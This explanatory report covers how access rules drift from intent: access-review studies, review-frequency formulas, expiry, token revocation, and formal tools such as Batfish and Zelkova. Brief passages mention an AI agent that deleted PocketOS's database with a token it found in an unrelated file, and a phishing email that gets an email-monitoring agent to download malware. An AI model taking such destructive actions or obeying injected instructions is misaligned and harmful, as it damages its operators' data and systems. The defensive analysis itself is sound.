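The best field data come from a large European telecommunications company that reviews its access grants every quarter. Kern's 2026 dissertation on identity and access management (IAM), *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, includes a study, conducted with Groll and others, of one of these reviews. The company asked 855 reviewers to decide on 71,464 grants held by 10,891 employees, an average of 84 decisions per reviewer.

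| Decision | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| None made | 3,461 | 4.8% |

Some of the approvals were wrong. The researchers trained a model on each reviewer's decisions and used the models to predict how other reviewers would have decided each case. They gave more weight to models trained on more similar cases. Their program flagged approvals that the other models tended to reject.

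In one large application, it flagged 33 of 34,744 approvals, and experts confirmed that 30 were mistakes. Four of the flagged approvals were for two employees who had left the company within the previous month. Their manager had removed their other permissions, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved these four. Other reviewers had apparently decided too quickly or pressed the wrong button.

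The 30 confirmed mistakes are a minimum, because the researchers chose a strict threshold to keep the number of flags small. The method also learns from the reviewers, so it can't detect a mistake that nearly all of them make.

Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, argue that reviewers at this company removed far too few access grants. The ten experts they asked estimated, on average, that 22.8% of grants in mid-sized and large organizations are excessive. If that share were true of this company, about 16,300 grants would have been excessive, and the reviewers would have found at most 5% of them.

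But the 22.8% is an average of ten estimates about organizations in general. This company held a review every quarter, so earlier reviews may already have removed most of the surplus. If so, 1.2% could be close to everything that had gone out of date since the last review. The removal rate could therefore result from careless reviewers or from a well-kept list. Removal rates also vary between organizations. At the investment bank that Sinclair and colleagues studied, most employees lost 30% to 50% of their permissions in a review.

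### Testing reviewers on known answers

To measure reviewers' accuracy, researchers need a list with known right answers. Baumer and colleagues created one for an invented marketing department, with 160 grants, half of them excessive. They asked 102 students, mostly in business informatics and IT security, to review it using a one-page description of the department's teams, which contained everything needed to decide correctly.

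A third of the students saw "keep" already selected for every grant, a third saw "remove", and a third had to choose without a default. The published averages imply the following counts.

| Default answer | Excessive grants removed (of 80) | Needed grants removed (of 80) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 8 | 26 minutes |
| Keep | 59 | 7 | 19 minutes |
| Remove | 64 | 13 | 21 minutes |

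Overall, the students removed about 76% of the excessive grants and 12% of the needed ones. The default affected how many grants they removed but made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Two students left the default in place for all 160 grants.

A detection rate of 76% is probably higher than most companies achieve. Managers rarely have a page that explains every permission, and removing one by mistake can stop a colleague's work. The students faced no such consequences, yet those who had no default still kept 58% of the grants when only half were needed. However, managers know their own departments better than the students knew an invented one.

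The students' mistakes would also cause problems at a company where most grants are needed. If 228 of 1,000 grants were excessive, as the experts estimated, reviewers as accurate as the students would remove about 174 of them, along with about 89 needed grants. About a third of all removals would therefore take away access that someone needed. Managers who see this may become more reluctant to remove anything.

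Spending longer didn't generally make students more accurate, but the six who finished in six minutes or less did much worse than average. Students also had a fairly good idea of how well they had done. The researchers therefore suggest asking reviewers to rate their own performance, although a manager whose boss will see the answer may be less frank than a student.

Two of the four researchers worked for Nexis, which sells the review software the students used, and the other two worked at the University of Regensburg.

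### Does a better interface help?

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed people who carry out access reviews and then designed a new interface, AuthzMap. The interviews suggested that reviewers need to know each user's job and how that user's access has changed over time, in addition to seeing a list of permissions.

The researchers compared AuthzMap with two commercial systems in a test with 340 participants. (The abstract of Jaferian's thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, gives 430.) The main benefit of AuthzMap was speed. People were more efficient with it in five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another.

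Requiring reviewers to explain their decisions may not help either. An expert whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed recalled a review that required a note for every grant, and one reviewer typed question marks into every field.

### How long does an outdated rule last?

Suppose a company reviews its rules every T months, and each review finds a given outdated rule with probability p. If the rule is equally likely to go out of date at any time between two reviews, the next review comes T/2 months later on average. It takes an average of 1/p reviews to find the rule. The first comes after T/2 months, and each of the remaining 1/p − 1 reviews adds T months:

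average time in force = T/2 + T × (1/p − 1) = T × (1/p − 1/2)

With a review every six months and p = 0.5, the average is 6 × (2 − 0.5) = 9 months.

| Time between reviews | p = 1 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months | 54 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 9 months | 27 months |
| 3 months | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | 4.5 months | 13.5 months |

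If the telecommunications company's reviewers really found only about 5% of excessive grants, a grant that became excessive would last around four and a half years despite the quarterly reviews.

The formula assumes that staff remove a rule as soon as a review finds it. If removal takes two months, the average rises by two months. The timing of reviews can also matter. If most contracts end on December 31, a company that reviews its rules in early January will find the outdated ones much sooner than a company that reviews them in early December.

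The assumption most likely to fail is that each review is independent of the last. A manager who approved a grant in spring because its name was unclear will probably approve it again in autumn. Suppose reviewers have a 90% chance of finding each rule in one half of the outdated rules, and a 10% chance of finding each rule in the other half. The average chance is still 50%, but with reviews every six months, an outdated rule stays in force for an average of about 30 months, not nine. The rules that are easy to find last less than four months on average, and the ones that are hard to find last 57.

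Language models can make the same mistakes from one run to the next. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's test, all nine runs missed the same 12 of the 47 real stale statements. If the runs had been independent, fewer than one statement, on average, would have been missed by all nine.

### Better reviews or more frequent ones?

Halving the time between reviews halves the average time an outdated rule stays in force. Doubling the chance that each review finds the rule reduces the average slightly more, and the difference is a quarter of the original interval. For example, with reviews every six months and a 20% chance of finding the rule at each one, the average is 27 months. Quarterly reviews reduce it to 13.5 months, while raising the chance to 40% instead reduces it to 12.

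When each review finds more than two thirds of outdated rules, doubling the frequency of reviews helps more than any gain in accuracy. For example, if six-monthly reviews each find 80% of outdated rules, a rule is outdated for an average of 4.5 months before a review finds it. Perfect accuracy would cut this to three months, but quarterly reviews with the same 80% accuracy would cut it to 2.3.

More frequent reviews also mean more work, which may make reviewers less careful. If a company reviews its rules twice as often but reviewers become half as likely to notice an outdated one, that rule stays in force longer on average. For example, if each six-monthly review has a 50% chance of catching an outdated rule, switching to quarterly reviews helps only if that chance stays above about 29%.

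Companies sometimes hold reviews more often for reasons other than finding more outdated rules. Baumer and colleagues, drawing on interviews by Jaferian and colleagues, report that some organizations that need only a yearly review hold one every quarter in case too few managers take part. Large organizations may not finish one review before the next begins.

A company with limited time could instead review risky access more often than other access. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, an article from ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, suggests reviewing high-risk access to transactions every quarter and read-only access once a year. That seems reasonable if a mistake with read-only access does little harm, but permission to read salaries or patients' records may be as sensitive as permission to change them.

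### Reviews after a change

A company can also review rules after an event that could make them outdated. ANAO, Australia's national auditor, lists resignation, dismissal, transfer to another government body and extended leave as reasons to remove someone's access. Transfers include those caused by government reorganizations, which resemble mergers between companies.

A review triggered by a change in the organization can find an outdated rule immediately. Suppose a company reviews its rules every six months, and each review has a 50% chance of catching any given outdated rule. Outdated rules then last nine months on average. If every relevant change also triggered an immediate review with the same accuracy, half of the outdated rules would be removed immediately and the rest would last another nine months on average, so the overall average would be 4.5 months. If only half of the changes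 triggered a review, the average would be 6.75 months. Reviewers may also be more accurate just after a change, because they know what has changed and have fewer rules to check.

Periodic review depends on the right people hearing about a change, which Bauer and colleagues found doesn't always happen. In Alberta, the auditor tested 25 accounts and found 13 still on the network that should have been removed. Former employees had used five of these to log in after their jobs ended, mainly to look at their own employment records, CTV News reported. MeriTalk reported that the US tax agency had been slow to revoke access for employees on administrative leave and had not regularly reviewed permissions in key systems.

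*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether the people responsible for an AI agent can actually reject its actions or stop it, and repeating the test whenever permissions, types of action or recovery methods change. Switching to a new model is another reason to review an agent's rules.

Using both scheduled reviews and reviews after a change can catch outdated rules that either would miss alone. ISACA's article suggests reviewing access when an employee's role or permissions change, then using a scheduled review for whatever those checks haven't covered. At the invented company, the end of the partner's contract could trigger a review of rule 3. The promise to the large customer might not trigger a review of rule 4, so nobody would check that rule until the next scheduled review, and the reviewer would still need to know about the promise.

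## Is it safe to let rules expire, or to delete those nobody uses?

In an access review, a rule normally stays in force unless someone removes it. Expiry reverses this default by ending the rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Organizations can also delete rules that have matched nothing for several months.

Letting rules expire or deleting unused ones is fairly safe when the rules grant permissions, because people who lose access they need usually ask for it back. It is much riskier when the rules prohibit or monitor something, because nobody may notice that a safeguard is missing until an attacker has taken advantage of it.

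Expiry also ends some permissions that people still need. Reviewers at the European telecommunications company left 3,461 grants undecided. The experts estimated that 22.8% of grants are excessive in organizations in general. If that rate applied to the undecided grants, letting them expire would have removed about 789 excessive grants and 2,672 needed ones.

### When a rule expires too early

Suppose the invented company's five original rules all still match its intent, and one expires by mistake. The effect depends on which rule expires.

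| Rule that expires | Effect | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow accounts to reach the payroll server | Rule 2 blocks the accounts department | The accounts department, by the next payday |
| 2. Deny everyone else access to the payroll server | Rule 4 lets all of head office connect | Probably nobody |
| 3. Allow the partner to reach the order database | Rule 5 blocks the partner | The partner, the same day |
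| 4. Allow head office to reach all servers | Rule 5 blocks most of head office | Staff, within minutes |
| 5. Deny everything else | None if the firewall blocks unmatched traffic anyway; otherwise outsiders can get in | Probably nobody |

The company could safely give rule 3 an end date, ideally the date the contract ends. If the two companies extend the contract but forget to extend the rule, the partner will call to report the problem. For rule 2, a reminder is better than an end date. Someone gets a message to check the rule, which stays in force until that person removes it.

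Some prohibitions suit an expiry date because they were always temporary, such as a block on a file-sharing service during a virus outbreak. Even then, someone needs to check that the outbreak is over before the block ends.

An expired permission can also cause serious harm before anyone restores it. For example, an engineer whose emergency login has expired may not find out until they need it.

### The expired certificate at Equifax

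GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US government's audit agency, describes a break-in at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. In July 2017, administrators discovered that attackers had entered the online portal that held documents about consumers' disputes. The attackers obtained personal information about at least 145.5 million people.

Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of an attack. To inspect encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, a file that proves a machine's identity until a set date. When the certificate expired, the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. The Shostack + Friends Blog quotes GAO's finding that the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach. A House of Representatives committee later put the gap at 19 months.

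GAO lists detection as one of four main factors in the breach, along with identification, the separation of databases from one another, and data governance. A valid certificate would have given Equifax a better chance of noticing the attackers, though it might not have kept them out.

The lapse could go unnoticed because encrypted traffic still reached its destination. If the device had blocked everything it couldn't inspect, the failure would have interrupted people's work and someone would probably have reported it. But a forgotten renewal could then take a website offline, so the designer has to choose between risking an outage and risking an unnoticed gap in monitoring.

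On the same blog, Adam Shostack asks whether an organization would notice if one of its many intrusion detectors produced no alerts for a week. Hospitals found alerts that weren't firing by graphing how often each one fired. A company could likewise graph how many encrypted connections its inspection devices inspect, and investigate when the number drops to zero.

### How long should a permission last?

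If nobody renews permissions they no longer need, a permission lasts on average for half its term after the need for it ends. Shorter terms therefore remove unneeded permissions sooner, but people have to renew the ones they still need more frequently.

| Term | Average life of an unneeded permission | Yearly renewals for 1,000 needed permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 1,000 |
| 90 days | 45 days | About 4,100 |
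| 1 week | 3.5 days | About 52,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | About 8.8 million |

People who have to renew dozens of permissions may start renewing all of them without thinking. Suppose they renew 80% of the permissions they no longer need. With a 90-day term, the formula for periodic reviews gives an unneeded permission an average life of 90 × (1/0.2 − 1/2) = 405 days, nine times as long as in the table.

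When permissions last only an hour or a week, a program has to renew them. If it does so without checking whether anyone still needs them, they never really end. Nadia's forgotten spreadsheet program could renew its own access to the order database every night for years.

### Temporary access for people and agents

Organizations can also keep permissions switched off until someone needs them. With just-in-time access, a person or program requests a permission for a particular task and loses it soon afterwards. Fisher and Galluzzo's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 NIST article on AI agents' credentials, says this practice is still far from universal.

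Fisher and Galluzzo explain that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get it working. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and people often leave such keys unprotected in settings files and logs. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the token it used in an unrelated file. Many agents exist only briefly, and Fisher and Galluzzo argue that an agent's credentials and permissions should be just as short-lived. Existing standards allow this.

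NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which contains questions to shape a demonstration project but sets no requirements. According to the announcement of Galluzzo's November 10 talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), there were over 600 formal responses, and the talk will cover next steps.

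In May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand jointly advised organizations to adopt agents gradually and give them only low-risk tasks. In its summary of the guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) also calls for strict limits on agents' privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight.

Removing permissions an agent doesn't need limits what an attacker can do after taking control of it. An attacker can take control by hiding instructions in something the agent reads. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker can then misuse any access the agent has at that moment.

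Temporary access can lead to constant requests for approval. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that users who see too many requests learn to click "allow" automatically to keep working. They mention approved "flight plans", in which a user agrees to a set of actions in advance, as one way to reduce the requests. But a plan can go out of date if the policy changes while the agent is carrying it out.

### When a credential outlasts the permission

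Withdrawing a permission doesn't always stop an agent immediately. Many systems give a program a token, a signed digital statement of what it may do. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft guide, compares two ways of checking access. In one, each application checks the user's current status with a central server, so an administrator can cut off access there. In the other, the application accepts the token without contacting the server, because the token contains all the information the application needs. The second method works better for large systems and across organizations, but it makes access harder to revoke.

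Packt's *Managing tokens*, a guide to the login system Keycloak, warns that applications may accept an unexpired token after its session has ended. IDPro, an association of identity-management professionals, considers real-time revocation ideal but advises organizations without it to choose token lifetimes carefully.

If applications check only the token, an agent can keep working until the token expires, even after an administrator withdraws the permission. The delay can be almost as long as the token's lifetime, and it averages half the lifetime if the withdrawal is equally likely at any point during that time. With an eight-hour token, the delay could be up to eight hours, or four on average.

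Some designs use much shorter lifetimes. IETF's *Tx-Tokens* (2023), an early draft of an internet standard for tokens that programs pass to each other, gives five minutes as an example. A short lifetime greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

A short token lifetime also doesn't end access if nobody withdraws the permission. NIST describes refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. If the former partner's agent gets a new five-minute token whenever it requests one, it can keep collecting the invented company's orders indefinitely.

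### Rechecking the policy when the agent acts

A policy can also change after an agent checks it but before the agent acts. For example, an agent that buys supplies may check the stock, the supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval, then take several seconds to decide on an order. Any of these could change in that time. An ordinary database protects its own records from conflicting changes, but it doesn't check whether a policy or approval stored elsewhere is still valid.

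He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, propose checking again at the moment the order takes effect. Their system works in four steps:

1. Trusted software records everything the agent sees, including the versions of policies and approvals.
2. When the agent proposes an order, the system locks the relevant records so that nobody can change them during the check.
3. It compares the current records with the ones the agent saw.
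4. If the order passes, the system carries it out and saves a receipt before releasing the locks.

The strict version of the system rejects the order if any recorded input has changed. The compatible version accepts the order if it still satisfies the current policy and data.

He and Yu tested a prototype with 28 sequences of events, each run 100 times. Some involved a change while the agent was working.

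| Change before the order took effect | Ordinary database | Strict version | Compatible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock records | Accepted the outdated order in 48% of runs | Rejected every order | Accepted orders that still met the conditions |
| Spending policy | Accepted every order | Rejected every order | Accepted orders that the new policy allowed |
| Manager's approval withdrawn | Accepted every order | Rejected every order | Rejected every order |

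The check added an average of 3.22 milliseconds, about 0.2% of the 1.4 seconds that the simulated agents spent on each decision. Rejected orders are a bigger drawback than this delay. When inputs changed during 20% of the transactions, the strict version completed 80.1% of them and the compatible version completed 92.8%.

He and Yu report that neither version made an unsafe decision, but one of their examples casts doubt on this. In that test, an agent proposed an order of 60 while existing commitments rose from 20 to 45 and the limit fell from 100 to 80. The compatible version accepted the order in all 100 runs. He and Yu say this was correct because 60 + 45 is within the limit of 80, but the sum is 105. Either the published numbers are wrong or the prototype accepted orders that pushed the total over the limit.

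The tests used simulated agents and a database that He and Yu created, so they don't show how well the system would work in a real company. He and Yu also acknowledge that the system protects only against changes to inputs it has recorded, and that every program that changes the protected data must follow the same locking procedure.

The compatible version can also accept choices that the agent would have made differently under the new policy. Suppose an agent chooses a supplier because the old policy favored the cheapest one, but the new policy favors the fastest. If the new policy still permits the order, the system accepts it.

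### How many ad-blocking rules does anyone use?

Expiry dates and last-minute checks don't help with the thousands of old rules that have no end date. Organizations can try to find the unnecessary ones by recording which rules ever match anything.

*Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) applied this method to EasyList, the most popular list of rules for blocking advertisements. Over nine years, its maintainers added 124,615 rules and removed 52,146. Half of the removed rules had been on the list for more than 3.8 years.

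The researchers had a program visit 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018. Half were among the world's most popular sites, and the rest were chosen at random from less popular ones. They recorded every request for content, then checked which of EasyList's blocking rules and exceptions would have applied. They left out rules that only hide parts of a page.

Only 9.84% of the rules matched anything. The most useful rules tended to be old, although use didn't rise steadily with age. Among rules that matched at least once, those on the list when the study began matched an average of 6.14 times a day, compared with 0.65 for rules added during the study. One rule from 2010 matched 748,330 times.

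The program didn't log in to websites or browse as a person would, and it visited few pages on each site, so some of the "unused" rules probably help real users. Snyder and colleagues also point out that a rarely used rule may be especially valuable if it blocks something malicious.

### What happens without the unused rules?

Snyder and colleagues then compared three ways of using the list in an ad blocker. One checked every rule before each request. Another used only a short list of rules known to be useful. The third, a hybrid, checked the short list first and the remaining rules in the background after the request had gone out. If one of those remaining rules matched, the program added it to the short list.

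| | Full list | Short list only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules checked before each request | 39,132 | 3,259 | 3,259, rising to 3,445 |
| Requests let through by exceptions | 11,905 | 2,508 | 14,444 |
| Third parties contacted | 322,604 | 340,301 | 338,841 |

With the short list alone, exceptions applied much less often, so the ad blocker could block content that its maintainers wanted to allow. The list was probably missing a few common exceptions, since the number of times exceptions applied recovered when the hybrid restored some rules.

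The browser also contacted nearly 18,000 more third parties with the short list than with the full one. Snyder and colleagues attribute this to missing blocking rules, but the hybrid run had almost as large an increase even though it let through only 138 requests that it should have blocked. So most of the difference probably came from changes in the websites between visits. The experiment is stronger evidence that removing exceptions blocks too much than that removing the other rules allows too much.

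### Switching off half of a fraud detector's rules

Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020), in *ARMS*, measured whether rules were useful, not just how often they applied. They worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and studied two online merchants whose rules accepted payments, declined them or sent them to a person for review.

Their program replayed past payments with different combinations of rules switched off. It looked for a smaller set that performed about as well as the original, then tested that set on payments from a later month.

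At one merchant, the program switched off about half of 193 rules, and the remaining rules still caught at least 95% of the fraud that the full set had caught. At the other, it switched off about 80% of the rules, and the remaining rules did not flag many more legitimate payments. Under the 95% threshold, the shorter set could miss up to 50 of every 1,000 frauds that the full set caught.

The rules affect one another, so testing them one at a time wouldn't have been enough. When several rules match a payment, the one with the highest priority determines the outcome. Switching it off leaves the outcome to a lower-priority rule, possibly with the opposite result. Other rules work in pairs. For example, one adds a suspected fraudster's email address to a blacklist, and another declines payments from addresses on it. If someone removes the first because it rarely matches, the second stops catching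 new fraudsters.

Aparício and colleagues also describe how a rule can become outdated while still matching many payments. A rule may flag mostly fraudulent payments at first, then only legitimate ones after fraudsters change their methods. A count of matches would make this rule look useful.

At the first merchant, they couldn't properly test rules that decline payments automatically, because the merchant usually never finds out whether a declined payment was fraudulent. The program therefore left those rules on. A prohibition can be hard to judge because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

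The program ran only on past payments, which can't show how fraudsters would respond if a merchant removed a rule. They may discover the gap and return to a method that the rule had discouraged. At the second merchant, the rules marked for removal also varied over time, partly because the merchant kept changing its rules. When test periods were compared, 57% to 79% of the rules marked in either period were marked in both.

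### How long must a permission go unused?

Ninety days without use is weak evidence that nobody needs a permission. If people use it at random times, at an average rate of r times a year, the chance that they don't use it for t years is:

chance of no use = e^(−r × t)

A permission used once a year on average has a 78% chance (e^(−90/365)) of going unused in a given 90-day period. An administrator who deletes every permission unused for 90 days would therefore remove most permissions of this kind.

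| Average use | No use in 90 days | No use in 180 days | No use in 1 year | No use in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in five years | 95% | 91% | 82% | 67% |
| Once a year | 78% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| Four times a year | 37% | 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Once a month | 5% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

To reduce the risk to 5% for a permission with one use a year on average, the administrator would have to wait three years.

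Work with a fixed date is easier to handle than emergencies, which have no schedule. A 90-day record would miss a yearly tax filing about 75% of the time, but a record of slightly more than a year would always include it.

The number of mistakes also depends on how many permissions are unnecessary. Suppose a company has 1,000 permissions. Nobody needs 300 of them, staff use 600 every week, and they use each of the other 100 about once a year, at random times. After 90 days, the list of unused permissions would contain the 300 unneeded ones and about 78 that staff still need, so roughly one deletion in five would be a mistake. After a year, the list would still contain about 37 needed permissions, or roughly one in nine.

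Waiting longer reduces these mistakes but leaves the 300 unneeded permissions open to misuse in the meantime. Usage records also don't reveal leftovers that are still in use, such as the access of Nadia's spreadsheet program or the former partner's rule 3.

### Why an unused prohibition may still matter

A permission that nobody uses is of little benefit, except in an emergency. A prohibition can be valuable even if it never blocks anything, because employees may know about it and not attempt what it forbids, or the attack it would block may not have been tried yet.

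A firewall rule that has never blocked any traffic may still be needed, or it may be useless because the server it protects no longer exists or an earlier rule already blocks the same traffic. A hit count of zero doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the administrator has to find out what the rule protects and whether anything else provides the same protection.

Written instructions for AI agents are even harder to judge this way, because there is often no record of whether an instruction influenced what the agent did. If an agent never deletes a customer's files, its log won't show whether an instruction prevented it or no task required it.

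### Switching a rule off before deleting it

An organization can limit the harm from these mistakes by disabling a rule and keeping a copy that someone can restore quickly. Anyone who still needs a disabled permission is refused access and asks for the permission back. The administrator can then restore exactly the old permission, without the trial and error that often leads people to grant too much.

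A short trial reveals little about rarely used permissions. If staff use a permission once a year on average, the chance that anyone will need it in a given 30 days is only about 8%. Of the 78 needed permissions that a 90-day record would miss, a 30-day trial would reveal about six. The company should therefore keep the copies for years, which adds little risk because a disabled permission no longer gives anyone access.

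Snyder and colleagues' hybrid ad blocker shows how a similar method can work for prohibitions. It checked the disabled rules in the background and restored 186 of them as soon as they matched. It let through 138 unwanted requests before restoring the rules that would have blocked them. In another 48 cases the matching rule was an exception, and applying it late didn't affect users.

Such errors are tolerable in an ad blocker because each one affects a single request. They may not be tolerable in a firewall, since the first connection that a disabled rule would have blocked could be the one an attacker needs. Administrators should use this method only for prohibitions whose failure would do little harm, and leave the others in force while they investigate.

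Restoring access quickly also depends on someone being available to approve it. If a hospital disables a doctor's access to a rarely used system, the doctor needs a way to regain it at night, such as break-glass access.

The person who restores access also has to check who is asking for it. If the invented company's technician disables rule 3, the former partner may complain that its nightly collection of orders has stopped. Restoring the rule in response would reopen access that should have ended with the contract.

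## Can tests and formal analysis keep rules matched to intent?

Before a technician changes a firewall, a program can check the change's effects in three ways. It can run example tests, which are lists of requests with the right answer for each. It can check invariants, which are statements that must hold for every possible request, such as "no outsider can reach the payroll server". It can also run a change analysis, which looks for any request that the old and new rule sets treat differently.

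Tests and formal analysis are good at catching mistakes in an edit. They help less with outdated rules, because they compare the rules with a written statement of intent or an earlier version of the rules, and either can also be out of date.

### Three checks on one firewall

Suppose the invented company still runs its own payroll and works with its partner, but has just opened the new office. No rule lets the new office (10.2.x.x) reach the order database. Rule 4 lets head office (10.1.x.x) reach the servers. To give the new office access, a technician widens Rule 4 to all 10.x.x.x addresses, then runs five example tests.

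| Request | Right answer | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk (10.1.2.15) to payroll server | Allow | Pass | Pass |
| Engineer (10.1.5.7) to payroll server | Deny | Pass | Pass |
| Partner (198.51.100.8) to order database | Allow | Pass | Pass |
| Stranger (203.0.113.9) to order database | Deny | Pass | Pass |
| New office (10.2.0.15) to order database | Allow | Fail | Pass |

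The new rules pass every test because no test covers the other networks the rules would admit, such as a visitor network added later.

An invariant can catch this mistake. Suppose the company has recorded the invariant that only head office, the new office and the partner may reach the order database. A program searches for a request from anywhere else that the new rules would let reach the database. It finds one from 10.7.0.5, so the invariant fails. A vaguer invariant, such as "nobody outside the company and its partner can reach the database", would have passed, because a visitor network belongs to the company.

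Change analysis needs no statement of intent. If old(x) is the old rules' decision on a request x, and new(x) is the new rules' decision, the program searches for an x such that:

old(x) ≠ new(x)

The request from 10.7.0.5 is again one of the results, since the old rules deny it and the new ones allow it. The edit opens 255 blocks of addresses (10.0.x.x to 10.255.x.x, except 10.1.x.x), although the technician meant to open only one. Comparing the rules reveals this even if nobody thought of visitors in advance, but a person still has to review the difference and decide whether the company wants it.

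### How can a program check every request?

Even if a request consists only of a source and a destination address, there are 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, possible requests. A computer that tried a billion a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Programs avoid trying every request by working with the conditions in the rules instead of individual addresses.

Let m₁ mean that a request matches rule 1, and so on. Because the firewall applies the first rule that matches, it allows a request in these cases:

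old(x) = m₁ or (not m₂ and (m₃ or m₄))

The formula for the new rules is the same, except that a wider condition, w, replaces m₄. The old and new rules can therefore disagree only about a request that matches w but none of the first four rules. Such a request comes from an address that begins with 10 but not 10.1, and goes to a server other than the payroll server. A program called a solver can work this out by combining the conditions. If the conditions contradict each other, no such request exists and the two rule sets are equivalent.

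Batfish, a program that checks network configurations, stores such conditions as decision diagrams. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) explains how these work. A tree that tested each bit of a 32-bit address in turn would have about 4.3 billion endpoints. Batfish merges identical branches and drops every test whose result makes no difference. To recognize an address that begins with 10.1, the diagram tests only the first 16 bits, because the other 16 don't matter.

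### Checking whole networks with Batfish

A packet may pass through many devices, each with its own rules. Batfish reads the configuration files of all the devices, simulates the routes packets would take, and works out which packets can get from one place to another. Engineers can therefore test a change before making it.

Brown and colleagues, who developed the program, measured its speed on 11 real networks with 75 to 2,735 devices. On the largest, which had nearly 16 million routes, a laptop took five minutes to run the whole analysis and answer 100 questions about what can reach a given destination, which is fast enough to check every change.

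An engineer changing how a network connected to its provider expected to edit two devices. Tests with Batfish showed that the change affected other devices too, and the engineer eventually had to edit ten. Brown and colleagues report anecdotes like this one but don't count prevented errors, so the benefit is hard to measure.

It can also be hard to tell Batfish what the network should do. "The computers in group A should reach those in group B" has at least four meanings, depending on whether it refers to all or only some of the computers in each group. Checking every possible packet also finds violations nobody cares about, such as a computer that can't reach a service when it fakes its address.

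When engineers run Batfish on a network that has evolved over years, it always finds errors and inconsistencies. The engineers usually leave these alone unless the risk is serious, because a repair could cause a new fault. They are more willing to fix new errors immediately. Regular checks may therefore stop a rule set from getting worse without removing the errors it already has.

### Amazon's checks of access policies

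Amazon uses a solver to check the policies that control access to its customers' cloud resources. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, Zelkova, which turns each policy into a formula. Its basic operation is to check whether one policy allows anything that another doesn't.

In their example, one policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Another lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. The solver proves that the second policy allows everything the first does. The second policy also allows much more, including letting any stranger read the answers. A test that checked only students and teaching assistants on those two files would find no difference between the policies.

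Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in less than 160 milliseconds, and Amazon's services used it many millions of times a day. These figures show that the method is practical on a large scale, but they don't measure how many wrong permissions it removed.

Checking policies one at a time can give the wrong answer, because access may depend on several of them. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a store of photos whose policy grants access to another customer account as a whole. That account's own policy then grants the access to a role called Ace. Anyone using the role can open the photos, although Ace does not appear in the store's policy. The researchers built a model that combines the policies and compared it with Amazon's software and documentation, which led Amazon to revise the documentation.

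Few customers have the skills to write formal statements of what they want. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes how Amazon's Access Analyzer instead works out properties of the existing policies and asks the customer which are intended. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* explains the underlying method, which summarizes a complex policy as a short list of who has access.

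This approach suits outdated permissions better than a test does, because it doesn't need an earlier statement of intent. A former partner that still had access to the order database would appear in the summary, and a manager could recognize the name without understanding the policy. But the manager's answer reflects only what the company wants that day, so someone has to ask again later.

### Is it easier to delete old rules?

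Brown and colleagues report that engineers also use Batfish when they clean up long access lists. They remove entries that are redundant, unreachable or no longer relevant, then check the shorter list. Backes and colleagues mention that Microsoft's SecGuru also uses a solver to compare network rule sets.

If an entry is redundant or unreachable, change analysis proves that deleting it affects no request. The technician can then delete it safely, provided the program models the firewall correctly.

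Deleting a rule that is no longer relevant still changes what the firewall allows. If the technician removes rule 3, change analysis shows that 256 sources, all of them the partner's addresses, can no longer reach the order database. The analysis doesn't show whether the partner still needs access. But with this result, the technician can ask the orders department whether the partner should still be able to collect the company's orders, which the department can answer without understanding the firewall rule.

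### Can programs find and repair faulty rules?

Programs are good at finding rules that interfere with one another. *Wall-PROV* (Al Farooq, Akash and Sarker, 2026), a workshop paper from the NDSS security conference, tests a method that takes each packet in a firewall's log and looks for other rules that would also have matched it. The method doesn't use a language model. It found all 56 conflicts, such as shadowed and redundant rules, that the researchers had deliberately included in a set of about 40 rules.

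The researchers don't report an error rate on a working firewall. Their method also misses a conflict until a packet that matches both rules appears in the log, and they generated the traffic themselves. They note that organizations don't usually repeat formal checks after every rule change, which is one reason to use logs.

Language models can also propose repairs, but they need a description of what the rules should do. *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) gave a small model 282 faulty Amazon policies from a help forum, along with lists of requests that each policy should allow or deny. The model had up to five attempts to repair each policy, and a solver checked each attempt. In one version of the experiment, the solver also identified for the model which parts of the policy had caused the errors.

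| Requests to get right | Fully repaired without the solver's diagnosis | Fully repaired with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
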